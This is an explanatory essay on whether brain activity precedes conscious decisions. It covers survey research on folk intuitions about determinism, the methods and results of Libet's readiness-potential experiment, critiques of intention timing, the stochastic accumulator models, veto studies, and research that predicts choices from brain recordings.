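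Nichols and Knobe suspected that the murders made people angry enough to blame the murderer despite their own theory of responsibility. In a follow-up, 64 per cent held a rapist in a deterministic universe fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes. Participants were judging responsibility, which they may not equate with free will. Still, the majority gave opposite answers about two men in the same universe, which is awkward for both sides.

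Nahmias thinks many people who give incompatibilist answers have misunderstood determinism. They take it to mean that events bypass a person's thoughts, so her decisions make no difference. That would threaten free will, but determinism does not imply it, because her decisions would be among the causes of what happens.

He also tested one of Harris's examples, in which a brain scanner reveals people's choices before they are aware of them. In Nahmias's version, a neuroscientist called Dr Black secretly monitors Mr Jones's brain in a voting booth and will alter its activity if it shows that Jones is not going to vote for the Democrat. It shows that he is, so Black does nothing. Nearly 70 per cent of participants agreed that Jones voted of his own free will and was responsible for his vote, about 20 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Only a minority thought he could have chosen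 not to vote for the Democrat. These results support Frankfurt's 1969 argument, based on a similar case, that responsibility does not require being able to do otherwise. They are weaker evidence about determinism, since participants could assume that Jones's brain activity was his own deliberation and that nothing earlier had fixed it.

Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* describes a survey in which more than 600 people rated how free other people's choices seemed. They tended to rate trivial choices, such as which sock to put on first, just as free as important ones, such as where to go on holiday. So they do not seem to reserve the word "free" for decisions that take deliberation, though Nahmias's definition might suggest they would.

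According to Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, the philosopher Andrew Latham argues that the ordinary concept of free will is conditional. Roughly, if people turn out to have the power to make undetermined choices, free will is that power, and if they don't, it is whatever they actually use when they deliberate. This could explain why people assume that choices are undetermined but don't give up on free will when they imagine that choices are determined.

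### Does choosing feel undetermined?

A person could have a compatibilist concept of free will and still experience her choices as undetermined. In 2013, Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Nichols asked people to consider what it was like to be able to choose between options, described determinism, and asked whether the experience was consistent with it. Participants generally said that it was not, whether the choice was real or imagined, current or past, or morally important or trivial. When the question was explicitly about not knowing what one would do, people found this compatible with determinism, so they do not seem to have been confusing an open future with an unknown one.

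This is the best evidence that the feeling commits people to something that could be false. But besides reporting an experience, participants were judging what it implied about a philosophical thesis they had just read. If Nahmias is right that people confuse determinism with bypassing, the same confusion could have affected their answers.

If the woman at eleven feels only that coffee and tea are both available, and that she will have whichever she decides on, her feeling is accurate even if determinism is true. If she feels that either could happen with everything up to that moment exactly the same, determinism would make her feeling false, and physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. If she also feels that she is creating her thoughts from nothing, she is wrong whatever the physics, but none of these studies found that people feel this. In all three cases, she is right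 that what she drinks depends on what she decides.

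## Does the brain begin an action before the person decides? Libet's experiment

If the woman's drink at eleven depends on her decision, the timing of that decision matters. Most people would say that she makes up her mind and her brain then sets her arm moving. Benjamin Libet tested this order in the early 1980s. He found that the readiness potential began before the time people reported first wanting to move. This is the main evidence for claim A, that actions start in the brain before the person is aware of deciding.

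### How to record a readiness potential

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that when people move at times of their own choosing, an electrode at the top of the head picks up a voltage that drifts slowly in the negative direction, starting a second or more before the movement. The drift is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), as Lavazza (2016) notes in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, and the brain's other electrical activity hides it on any single occasion.

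Researchers therefore ask a person to make the same movement many times. Electrodes on the forearm record when the muscle starts to contract, and the researchers align the scalp recordings to these moments and average them. Activity unrelated to the movement is positive in some recordings and negative in others, so most of it cancels out, while activity that regularly precedes the movement remains. The leftover noise shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. If the unrelated activity typically varies by 20 microvolts, an average of 40 recordings contains about 3 microvolts of noise, which is low enough for the drift to show.

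Averaging 40 movements produces a single curve, which does not show when the potential began before any one of them. It can also make the potential seem to start too early. If 10 of the potentials began one second before the movement and 30 began 300 milliseconds before it, the average curve would start to drift one second before. The average also includes only stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement, because muscle activity is used to mark time zero.

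### What Libet's participants did

The neurobiologist John Eccles speculated that people must become conscious of an intention before the readiness potential begins. Libet (1999) later explained that the traditional view of the will predicts this, because it holds that conscious will commands the brain to act. But the potential began half a second or more before the movement, and Libet thought it unlikely that people were conscious of wanting to move that early.

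To find out, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied six right-handed students. The results come from five of them, because the sixth student's brain potentials were so weak that little of her data was usable. After training, each student came for six to eight half-day sessions, usually one a week.

1. The student lay back in a lounge chair, heard a tone, relaxed, and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away.
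2. A spot of light began to circle the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but it took 2.56 seconds to go round. The edge had the usual numbers from a clock face, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds.
3. The student let the spot go round once and then, whenever she felt like it, quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand.
4. The spot continued for a further half-second or more, by an amount that varied at random, so that its final position gave nothing away.
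5. The student reported where the spot had been at a certain moment.

In most sessions Libet's team also told the students to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.

In each series of 40 trials, students reported the time of one kind of event. For the W judgement, they reported when they first became aware of wanting to move. For the M judgement, they reported when they became aware of actually moving. For the S judgement, they did not move, and reported when they felt a faint electrical pulse that the experimenters delivered to the back of the hand at unpredictable times. In some sessions, the students read the spot's position at that moment off the dial. In others, the spot jumped to a new position after the trial, and they said whether the spot had passed that position before or after the moment in question. The two methods gave similar times.

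On average, students placed W about 200 milliseconds before the muscle began to contract. They placed S about 50 milliseconds before the pulse, which must be an error because the pulse had not yet arrived. Libet's team treated this error as each student's bias in using the clock, and subtracting it moved W to about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Students placed M about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the team suggested that they were noticing the outgoing command to the muscle rather than sensations from the arm.

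In some series the students said they had planned some movements a little in advance, and in others they said they had planned none. The potential began much earlier in the series with planning. All times in the table are averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

| Series | Number of series | Start of potential | W judgement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
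| None planned | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| None planned, late potential | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

Writers usually quote the middle row, rounded to 550 and 200 milliseconds. Libet's team judged the starting times by eye, and a second investigator checked each one. They also calculated the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay, and by that measure the gap in the last row grows to 334 milliseconds.

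The potential began before the average W in all 37 series. In 26 of the 36 series that Libet's team checked trial by trial, none of the 40 W judgements came before the averaged potential began. They used this to answer the worry that a few unusually early potentials had made the average start too early. Such potentials could have distorted some series, but probably not every one, and the curves for unplanned movements rose too abruptly for a few early potentials to have set their starting point.

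Later experiments have mostly agreed with Libet's. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues that covered almost 40 studies. On average, the potential began 698 milliseconds before movement and W came 122 milliseconds before it. In the six studies that allowed a direct comparison, the gap between the two was 479 milliseconds. W varied a great deal between studies, coming 74 milliseconds before movement in one and 355 in another.

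### From the numbers to claim A

The argument from these results to claim A has several steps.

1. The readiness potential begins about 550 milliseconds before an unplanned movement.
2. The brain begins to bring about the movement when the potential begins.
3. The person first becomes conscious of deciding to move at W, about 200 milliseconds before the movement.
4. So the brain begins the movement about 350 milliseconds before the person is conscious of deciding.
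5. Other actions are like these movements in this respect.
6. So actions start in the brain before the person is aware of deciding.

Libet's team accepted the argument only in part. They extended their result to other spontaneous acts, but said it did not rule out conscious initiation when someone deliberates first. They also thought a person might consciously stop a movement in the time left after W.

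The timing of the potential is well established, though neuroscientists now disagree about what its beginning marks. The claim about W assumes that people can report when a conscious event happened to within a few hundred milliseconds, and that the event they report is a decision.

### Can people read the time of an urge off a clock?

The experimenters knew exactly when each pulse reached the skin, so they could measure the error in the S judgements. They could not do this for W, because only the student had access to the urge. Libet's team acknowledged this, and replied that W was consistent across the two ways of reporting and reliably earlier than M. This shows that the students were not guessing at random, but their reports would be equally consistent if they were all mistaken in the same way about when the urge began.

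Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, developed the clock in the nineteenth century, long before Libet's experiment, because people make systematic mistakes when they judge where a moving pointer was at the time of another event. David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, had lost his job over this problem in 1796, when his timings of stars crossing the telescope did not match his supervisor's.

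*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews the mistakes people make when reading the clock. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which would make W too late. Attention and eye movements also affect the reading. People must also report a single moment, although many events last for a while. Even pressing a key usually takes more than 200 milliseconds, and two people may pick different points within it. An urge that builds up gradually would have no obvious point to report.

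The design of the clock affects when people report feeling the urge to move (W), which it should not do if they were simply reading off a time. In *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (2022), Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues had 25 participants press a key whenever they liked and report when they first felt the urge, using clocks that took 1.28, 2.56 or 5.12 seconds to go round. W was closer to the keypress on the fastest clock than on the standard 2.56-second one, by nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.95), which psychologists count as a large difference.

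A spatial error could contribute to this. If someone habitually reports a point three "seconds" too early on the dial, the error is about 130 milliseconds on the standard clock but only half that on the fast clock. The number of marks on the dial also mattered. W was earliest when the clock had only two marks, and about half a standard deviation later with the usual twelve (d = 0.52). The study was small because the pandemic stopped it before it reached the planned 40 participants, but it found these effects by changing only the clock.

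### Events after the movement change W

If an urge comes before a movement, nothing that happens after the movement should change when the urge occurred. Several experiments have tested whether later events change when people say it occurred.

Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham used magnetic pulses to shift W, the time at which people report first intending to move, in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007). Participants pressed a button when they liked and reported either W or the time of the movement. On half the trials they received a pulse over the presupplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps prepare movements, either as they moved or 200 milliseconds later. On the other trials the experimenters pointed the coil away from the head. The real pulses made reported W earlier, by 9 milliseconds when they came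 with the movement and by 16 when they came after it. They made the reported time of the movement later, by 14 and 9 milliseconds respectively. A pulse half a second after the movement had no such effect, nor did one over the primary motor cortex.

These shifts are tiny compared with a gap of 350 milliseconds, but they are interesting because a pulse delivered after the movement changed when people reported having intended to move. Either the experience of intending is not complete until after the movement, or the pulse changed how people remembered or reported an experience that was already over. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases W depends partly on what the brain does after the person has moved.

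In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (Banks and Isham, 2009), participants pressed a button and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later. The button gave no click or other feedback to the finger, and the beep seemed to mark the moment of the press. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided, and except with the shortest delay they placed the decision after their muscles had started to move. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on a video with a delay of 120 milliseconds, and the reported time of the decision moved 44 milliseconds later.

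Banks and Isham concluded that people mostly infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. People may estimate when they pressed the button and assume they decided just before that. The video result fits this only roughly, since W moved by about a third as much as the picture of the hand. This may be because participants could also feel their hand move, and the feeling was not delayed.

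Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017), in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, asked how people would know how much time to subtract. In their first experiment, students pressed a space bar and heard a tone either at once or half a second later. They judged the press to be 11 milliseconds earlier than it was when the tone was immediate, and 81 milliseconds later than it was when the tone was delayed. In a second experiment, the delay also affected when people thought they had decided. Participants adjusted their estimates with practice, which suggests that people learn how much to subtract partly from experience.

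*The Feeling of Volition as a Retrospective Observational Inference* (Wu, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants flexed a thumb whenever they chose. The first activity in the thumb muscle triggered a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, which made the thumb twitch. Many participants said the twitch came before their decision, and some felt as if the machine had read their mind, even though it could not have fired until they had started to move.

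People can even report a decision that they probably did not make. Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass had participants press a button as fast as possible when a stimulus appeared. On one trial in eight, the stimulus changed colour, which meant they should stop. On another one in eight, it changed to a different colour, which meant they should choose whether to press. When they pressed on a choice trial, they said whether they had chosen to or had been too late to stop. Some of the presses they called choices were as fast as presses on ordinary trials, which involved no choice, so these were probably failures to stop that the participants mistook for decisions.

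### Attention and practice

Asking people to watch for an urge may also change what happens in the brain. *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (Lau, Rogers and Passingham, 2006) reports more activity in the cingulate motor area when people timed their movements. Participants with larger increases judged their movements to be earlier. The researchers' earlier data suggested the same relationship between activity in the presupplementary motor area and W.

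In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) measured the readiness potential in 25 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and pressed a key while watching a Libet clock. When no tone followed the keypress, the early part of the potential was about 1.7 microvolts larger if participants had to report when they decided than if they had to report when they pressed. That is a large difference for a signal of a few microvolts. It appeared between 1,200 and 600 milliseconds before the keypress, a period of unconscious preparation according to Libet's argument.

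So the instruction to look out for a decision may alter the signal that researchers then compare with the decision. How much this matters to Libet's result is unclear. His team found that the potential had a similar shape and starting time whichever event the students were timing, and Kong and colleagues found no clear difference when a tone followed the keypress. As in the earlier experiments, the tone shifted the reported times of both the decision and the keypress towards it.

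Practice also affects W. Libet's team noticed that W was about 50 milliseconds earlier when students had already reported M in the same session. A replication by Dmitry Bredikhin and colleagues, which Neuroscience News describes in *A Fresh Look at Free Will*, also found earlier W judgements among people who had practised reporting M. But people without this practice still gave different times for W and M. It is not obvious why they would do this if W were only a guess based on the movement, though they might because the question implies that intentions come first.

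### How large could the error be?

If the conscious urge came as early as the potential, Libet's students must have reported W about 350 milliseconds too late. These experiments shifted W by far less, from 9 milliseconds to several tens of milliseconds. On their own, they cast doubt on his order of events only in the five series where the gap was 87 milliseconds.

But this reasoning assumes that W measures when people became conscious of deciding, with some error. If people instead infer when they must have decided, W will fall shortly before the movement whether they became conscious of deciding 200 milliseconds or two seconds before it. The size of the shifts then gives no upper limit on the error.

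A different method gives much earlier estimates of when people become aware of preparing to move. Participants move when they like, and a signal comes at random times. If they are already preparing to move when it comes, they must hold back, and otherwise they ignore it. Because people cancel the movements they know they are preparing, few movements occur in the period just after a signal, and researchers can use the length of that period to estimate when awareness begins. According to *Probing for intentions* (2025), the estimate is usually one to two seconds before the movement, so conscious intention could begin before the readiness potential.

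This method's weakness is that it assumes people can tell instantly whether they are preparing to move, and that checking does not affect the preparation. If the check takes 300 milliseconds, the estimate is 300 milliseconds too early, which would not explain the whole difference from the clock estimate. The two methods may be measuring different things, and people may be dimly aware of getting ready for some time before they feel an urge that they would report using the clock.

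### Is an urge to flex a decision?

Even if W were perfectly accurate, it would support claim A only if the students were timing a decision. Libet's team offered them several words for the experience, including "urge", "intention", "decision" and "wanting", and they usually chose "wanting" or "urge".

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks the difference between wanting to do something and intending to do it matters. In his account, which he set out with Triggiani and colleagues, wanting to do something can lead a person to intend to do it, but only the intention settles whether to do it. Their example is a man who wants to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. He has no plan until he decides on San Diego, when he forms an intention and starts making travel arrangements.

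A person can have an urge and decide not to act on it, as a dieter might after thinking of a taco. Libet's students reported urges that they did not act on, and then waited for another. If the decision to act comes after the urge, the brain activity 550 milliseconds before the movement could help produce the urge, and the person could still consciously decide at W or later whether to act on it.

The students had also decided long before this to flex their wrists 40 times in each series. They formed this distal intention after agreeing to take part and listening to the instructions, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were unconscious of it. They then only had to pick a moment for each flex, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. They were like a shopper who has decided to buy a tin of tomatoes and faces a shelf of identical tins. She may reach for one without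 consciously choosing that particular tin, but she still decided to buy tomatoes.

Some researchers reply that the free part was choosing when to move. Libet's team chose a flick of the wrist because it has no larger meaning and no outside cause, so if anything about it is up to the person, the timing is. The task is therefore a good example of action without external pressure, but a poor example of control guided by reasons, because the team told the students to let the urge come by itself, without reasons.

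W changes when the task involves more of a choice. In a study by Walsh and colleagues, participants either pressed a key in every trial or decided each time whether to press it or hold back at the last moment. W came 283 milliseconds before the keypress when they always pressed, and 408 when they had to choose. Having a real choice may make people aware of their intention earlier, or it may only make them judge the intention to be earlier.

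Mikkel Vinding and colleagues tried to time a distal intention, which is an intention to act later. Twenty-two participants chose a moment to form the intention to press a key, waited for the clock to go round once, and then pressed it. They reported forming the intention about 2,560 milliseconds before the press. About 380 milliseconds before that, their brains showed activity that did not appear when a signal told people to wait and press. So the pattern Libet found is not limited to last-moment urges. But these participants had also agreed beforehand to press the key, and they chose only when to start the countdown.

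Some voluntary acts may involve no earlier conscious decision. Han and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle's example of someone absorbed in a philosophical problem who gets up and walks across the room. She walks on purpose and knows she is walking, but she did not first form a conscious intention to walk. Claim A is probably true of acts like this, which is not very alarming, since few people thought that every step needed a decision.

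Lavazza objects that such experiments do not measure the kind of free will that matters when a court asks whether a violent man could have done otherwise. The method favours trivial actions, because a readiness potential emerges only from dozens of similar movements, and people seldom repeat an important decision that often.

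## What the readiness potential measures

Libet's argument for claim A, that actions start in the brain before the person is aware of deciding, also assumes that the brain starts to produce a movement when the readiness potential begins. Kornhuber and Deecke, who discovered the potential, took it as a sign of planning and preparation, and researchers rarely questioned this for more than 40 years. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that the early part of the potential could be noise that looks like preparation because of how researchers average it.

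### Three explanations of the slow rise

In most models, a movement begins when activity in the brain's motor areas reaches a threshold. The models differ in what causes the activity to reach it.

On the classic view, an unconscious decision comes first, and a strong input then pushes activity up to the threshold, so the start of the readiness potential marks the decision. *Probing for intentions*, by Jake Gavenas, Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz, was the first paper to state this view as a formal model. In this model, activity fluctuates randomly for a few seconds, the decision occurs, and the input then carries activity to the threshold in about a second. If the brain works like this, and if people's reports of when they decide are roughly accurate, claim A is true of the movements Libet studied.

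A stochastic accumulator can trigger a movement without such a decision. It adds up its inputs over time, including random ones, and triggers the movement when the total crosses a threshold. Psychologists first used accumulators to explain how people judge what they see. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, compare looking at something in daylight and in fog. In daylight, strong evidence quickly brings the signal to the threshold, but in fog the evidence is weak and random fluctuations matter more. Libet's students had no evidence about when to flex their wrists, so on this model random fluctuations largely determined when they moved.

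Activity in a linear ballistic accumulator rises at a constant speed, without noise. The speed varies randomly from trial to trial, and a faster rise produces an earlier movement. The rise begins early in every trial, so its start is not a decision to move. But the speed and starting height together fix when activity will reach the threshold, and they may do so seconds before the person feels any urge.

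All three models can produce an average curve that looks like the readiness potential, so the curve alone cannot show which is right.

### How noise can look like a ramp

Schurger and colleagues simulate activity, x, in steps of a thousandth of a second. At each step, x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step in seconds, and ξ is a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root is there because random steps partly cancel out, so the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the time. The other quantities stay the same throughout a trial.

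| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | A constant push upwards, from the participant's knowledge that she should move before too long | 0.11 |
| k | A leak, which pulls activity down more strongly the higher it is | 0.5 |
| c | The size of the noise | 0.1 |
| β | The threshold | 0.298 |

The units are arbitrary. Three simple calculations show how the model behaves with these values.

1. The push and the leak balance when I = kx, so activity settles around I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. It starts each trial at zero and covers about two-thirds of this distance in two seconds.
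2. Noise keeps moving activity away from that level. Each step adds c²Δt to the variance, and the leak removes about 2kΔt of whatever variance there is. These balance when the variance is c²/2k, so the typical spread is c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1.
3. The threshold is 0.298 − 0.22 = 0.078 above the resting level, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

Without noise, activity would level off at 0.22, below the threshold, and the participant would never move. Ordinary fluctuations in the noise are enough to carry activity over the threshold. If crossing it had no effect, activity would be above the threshold about a fifth of the time.

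A coin game shows why this noise looks like a ramp after averaging. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, climbs one stair for heads and goes down one for tails, and stops when she first gets three stairs above her start. She must have been two stairs up before her last toss, and one stair up before the toss preceding it, because the game would already have ended if she had been three up. So every game ends with at least two heads in a row. If we line up a thousand games on their last toss and average her height, the curve ends in a steady climb, and someone who saw only the curve might think that something had started pushing her upwards.

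Researchers who study the readiness potential select their data in the same way, because they line up the recordings by when the movement began and leave out every fluctuation that did not end in one. Fluctuations in the model are also slow. After a random rise, activity takes about 1.4 seconds to fall halfway back to its resting level, so if it is high now, it was probably fairly high a second ago. For all the moments when activity is at the threshold, its average s seconds earlier is 0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s), which gives 0.237 three seconds before and 0.267 one second before. The participant moves at the first crossing, so activity must have stayed below the threshold until then, which makes the final climb steeper, as in the coin game.

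Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people who did Libet's task. They set the model's push, leak and threshold to match only how long participants waited before pressing a button. With the same values, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential from three seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in the curve. This is more impressive than a direct fit because they did not choose the values to match the curve.

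Unlike the classic view, the model also predicts that activity will sometimes be near the threshold when a person is not about to move, and that a person interrupted at such a moment should react faster. Schurger and colleagues tested this by repeating the task with clicks at random times, which told participants to press the button at once. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative on the fastest third of trials than on the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it. Some might have been about to press anyway, but the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened and left out those trials, about 4 per cent of the total.

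Crayfish also show a build-up of one to two seconds before walking. Schurger and colleagues think that slow fluctuations, which occur in many kinds of nervous system, could explain why such different animals show the same pattern.

On their model, the brain commits to moving when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Their participants said they first felt the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, on average. If the model is right, the 350 milliseconds Libet found between brain activity and awareness were mostly the time from an arbitrary point on a fluctuating curve to the decision.

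### Evidence that the potential is more than noise

Schurger and colleagues say their study shows only that the potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. Some findings suggest that it also reflects preparation for a particular movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) reviews studies in which the potential was larger before complex movements than before simple ones, and changed with force and effort. An accumulator model could allow for this, for instance with a higher threshold for harder movements, but does not predict it.

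Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, studied how much brain recordings differ from one trial to the next. Participants waited for a target to appear. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others the experimenters told them when to skip. The recordings became more alike before both kinds of skip, but more so before self-initiated ones. The accumulator model reproduced this only when the researchers also assumed that the noise shrinks before a self-initiated action. Something systematic may therefore happen before people move, even if noise affects the exact moment.

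Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, report that in about a third of individual trials the voltage before the movement shifts in the positive direction, so the negative curve appears only in the average. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the classic view that the potential is the brain's decision to move. The brain's other activity hides the potential on single trials, so some would show a positive shift even if every movement had a small negative potential before it.

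The details of the accumulator are also uncertain. The 2012 model assumed that neural noise is independent from one moment to the next. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that real neural noise is not, and suggests that the readiness potential may reflect the accumulator's input. He found larger potentials on trials with shorter waits, but Gavenas and colleagues looked for this difference in their own data and did not find it.

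### Do people know when the potential is building?

If the potential marked a decision or the start of preparation, people might be able to tell whether it was under way. Two experiments suggested that they can. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues interrupted participants at random times and told them to move at once if they were already preparing to. A negative drift like the readiness potential appeared before the interruptions when participants reported preparing, but not before the others. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect readiness potentials as they happened. People were more likely to say they had been preparing to move if they were interrupted when it had detected one.

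Gavenas and colleagues suspected that these results came from trials in which the interruption arrived too late for participants to stop moving. Asking people to move if they are preparing hides such trials, because a movement that was going to happen anyway looks like a response to the interruption. So they told their 24 participants to hold still if they were preparing to move.

1. The participant waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever she liked, without planning when.
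2. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random time before she had pressed.
3. She had to stop any movement she was preparing.
4. A second after the tone, a question appeared on the screen, and she answered with her other hand whether she had been preparing to move when the tone sounded.

On average, participants said yes after 27 per cent of the tones and no after 40 per cent, and were unsure after 9 per cent. After the remaining 24 per cent, they pressed the space bar anyway. The researchers treated a press within 200 milliseconds of the tone as too late to stop.

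Four participants had no visible readiness potential, so the main analysis covered the other 20. A potential preceded the tones that came too late, much as it preceded ordinary presses. But the voltage in the last quarter of a second before the tone did not differ between trials on which participants said yes and trials on which they said no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, so the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers counted the failures to stop as yes answers, a drift like the one in the earlier studies appeared.

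This is a good explanation of the result from Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, who also no longer found a difference when they later had participants answer with the other hand. It probably explains the computer result too. Gavenas and colleagues cite a system that could detect a coming movement only about 0.6 seconds ahead on average, whereas the potential starts more than 1.5 seconds ahead. Such systems therefore mostly respond to its later part. People may well be aware of the last stage of preparation, but there is little sign that they are aware of the early rise.

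The researchers then simulated the three models. If people answer by checking how high activity is when the tone sounds, both accumulators predict a difference before the tone, and so does the classic model if people can tell that the decision has occurred. The recordings showed no such difference. The simulations matched the recordings only when they combined a stochastic accumulator with a person who answers by checking whether activity rises or falls during the 200 milliseconds after the tone. This accumulator mostly adds up new noise, so its next movement depends very little on its earlier activity.

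This is weaker evidence for the stochastic accumulator than it may seem. The researchers also found that if people's answers have nothing to do with the potential, all the models fit equally well. The answers might instead depend on a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex. This rhythm was weaker before the tone when participants said yes, though the statistical evidence for this was mixed. Libet could also have replied that people would be unable to report an unconscious decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a conscious intention when the potential begins than against an unconscious decision.

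### Stopping a movement that has begun in the brain

Libet thought people could still stop a movement after becoming aware of the urge to make it, an ability known as the conscious veto. He therefore did not conclude that they have no free will.

In an earlier experiment, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement. Participants played a game against a computer that monitored their brain activity and gave a stop signal when it detected that a movement was coming. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group, reports that participants could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. After this point of no return, they could not avoid moving. The review notes that the point probably varies from trial to trial. Matsuhashi and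 Hallett had put it at about 130 milliseconds before movement, according to a 2019 article also called *Probing for intentions*.

The beginning of the potential does not make a movement inevitable. This is expected under the accumulator model, in which activity often rises and falls again without reaching the threshold. It is also compatible with the classic view, because a real decision can still be reversed.

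The result gives less support to Libet's veto. People say they feel the urge about 150 to 200 milliseconds before they move, which is close to the point of no return, so they may have little or no time left to stop. They might have slightly longer than this suggests, because the participants needed time to see the stop signal, and a person who changes her own mind does not. But the computer told the participants when to stop, so the experiment does not show whether a person's own conscious decision can also stop a movement.

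A veto would also need a cause, and it might begin unconsciously too. In *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013), participants chose between responding quickly to a signal and briefly holding back. Brain activity just before the signal differed depending on which they went on to choose. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a veto is free because nothing in the brain leads up to it, but less of a problem for compatibilists, who expect decisions to have causes. The difference was also between averages, so it does not show that the earlier activity had settled the choice on any particular trial.

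### Predicting choices before people make them

Early brain activity might reveal what a person is going to do even if it only sometimes leads to a movement. In a 2008 experiment by Soon and colleagues, participants lay in a scanner and watched a series of letters. They pressed a left or right button whenever they liked and reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned to predict from patterns of brain activity which button they would press. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it could predict this up to ten seconds before the reported decision.

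Ten seconds is far too long to be explained by errors in reporting, but the program was not very accurate. A random guess between two buttons would be right half the time, and Wittmann and colleagues describe the predictions as only slightly better. Activity seconds before the press could be a slight bias that makes one button more likely but leaves the choice open. The participants had no reason to prefer either button, so a small bias could easily tip their choice.

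In 2011, Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. Neurons in and around the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, began to change their firing about 1.5 seconds before the patients said they felt the urge to move. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* adds that the increase in firing was larger on the side of the brain opposite the hand the patient went on to use, which is the side that controls that hand. Single-neuron recordings are much more direct evidence than scalp recordings. But Schurger and colleagues argue that their objection also applies here, because the analysis covered only stretches of recording that ended in a movement.

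Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, show how misleading this selection can be. They imagine someone wandering at random along a line between two walls, each with a light switch. He presses a switch whenever he reaches one, but the power comes on only for rare, random instants, so the lights hardly ever flash. They simulated many such walks, kept only the steps leading up to a flash, and gave them to the kind of program that Soon's team had used. The program could predict well before the flash which light would come on.

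The program succeeded because a man at the left wall was probably on the left side of the room a little earlier. Yet his position at an ordinary moment is almost no help in predicting which light will flash next, because he will usually cross the room many times before the power comes on. The more slowly he moves, the earlier the program can predict the light. When Rusconi and Valleriani let him jump to any position at each step, the program could no longer predict it in advance.

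This shows that a program's early success is not enough to prove an early decision, though it does not show that Soon's and Fried's results came from the same source. Slow changes do occur in the brain. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a 2017 scanning study, found that activity in both sensory and motor areas rose several seconds before self-initiated movements.

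Some predictions are genuine, since computers can detect a coming movement in real time, about half a second ahead. But an event can be predictable before it is settled. A football team that leads by two goals at half-time will probably win, but it can still lose. On the accumulator model, activity close to the threshold likewise makes a movement likely but not certain.

### Choices that matter

Participants in these experiments mostly chose when to press a button or which of two meaningless buttons to press. If the potential comes from noise that breaks a tie between equally good options, it should be much weaker before choices that people make for reasons. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this with charitable donations, using recordings from 18 people.

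Participants first rated a range of causes. They then saw the names of two non-profit organisations at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, they chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants saw the same kind of display and made the same movements in both cases, and only the consequences differed.

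Participants took the meaningful donation choices seriously. They needed 2.3 seconds on average for these, compared with 1 second for the arbitrary ones, and their choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary ones. The usual readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices. Before the meaningful ones, the voltage in the last half-second was not reliably different from zero. When the researchers measured both kinds from the same point before the keypress, the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential before meaningful choices as if there was one. The voltage sloped significantly downward before arbitrary choices in 14 of the 18 participants, and before meaningful choices in five.

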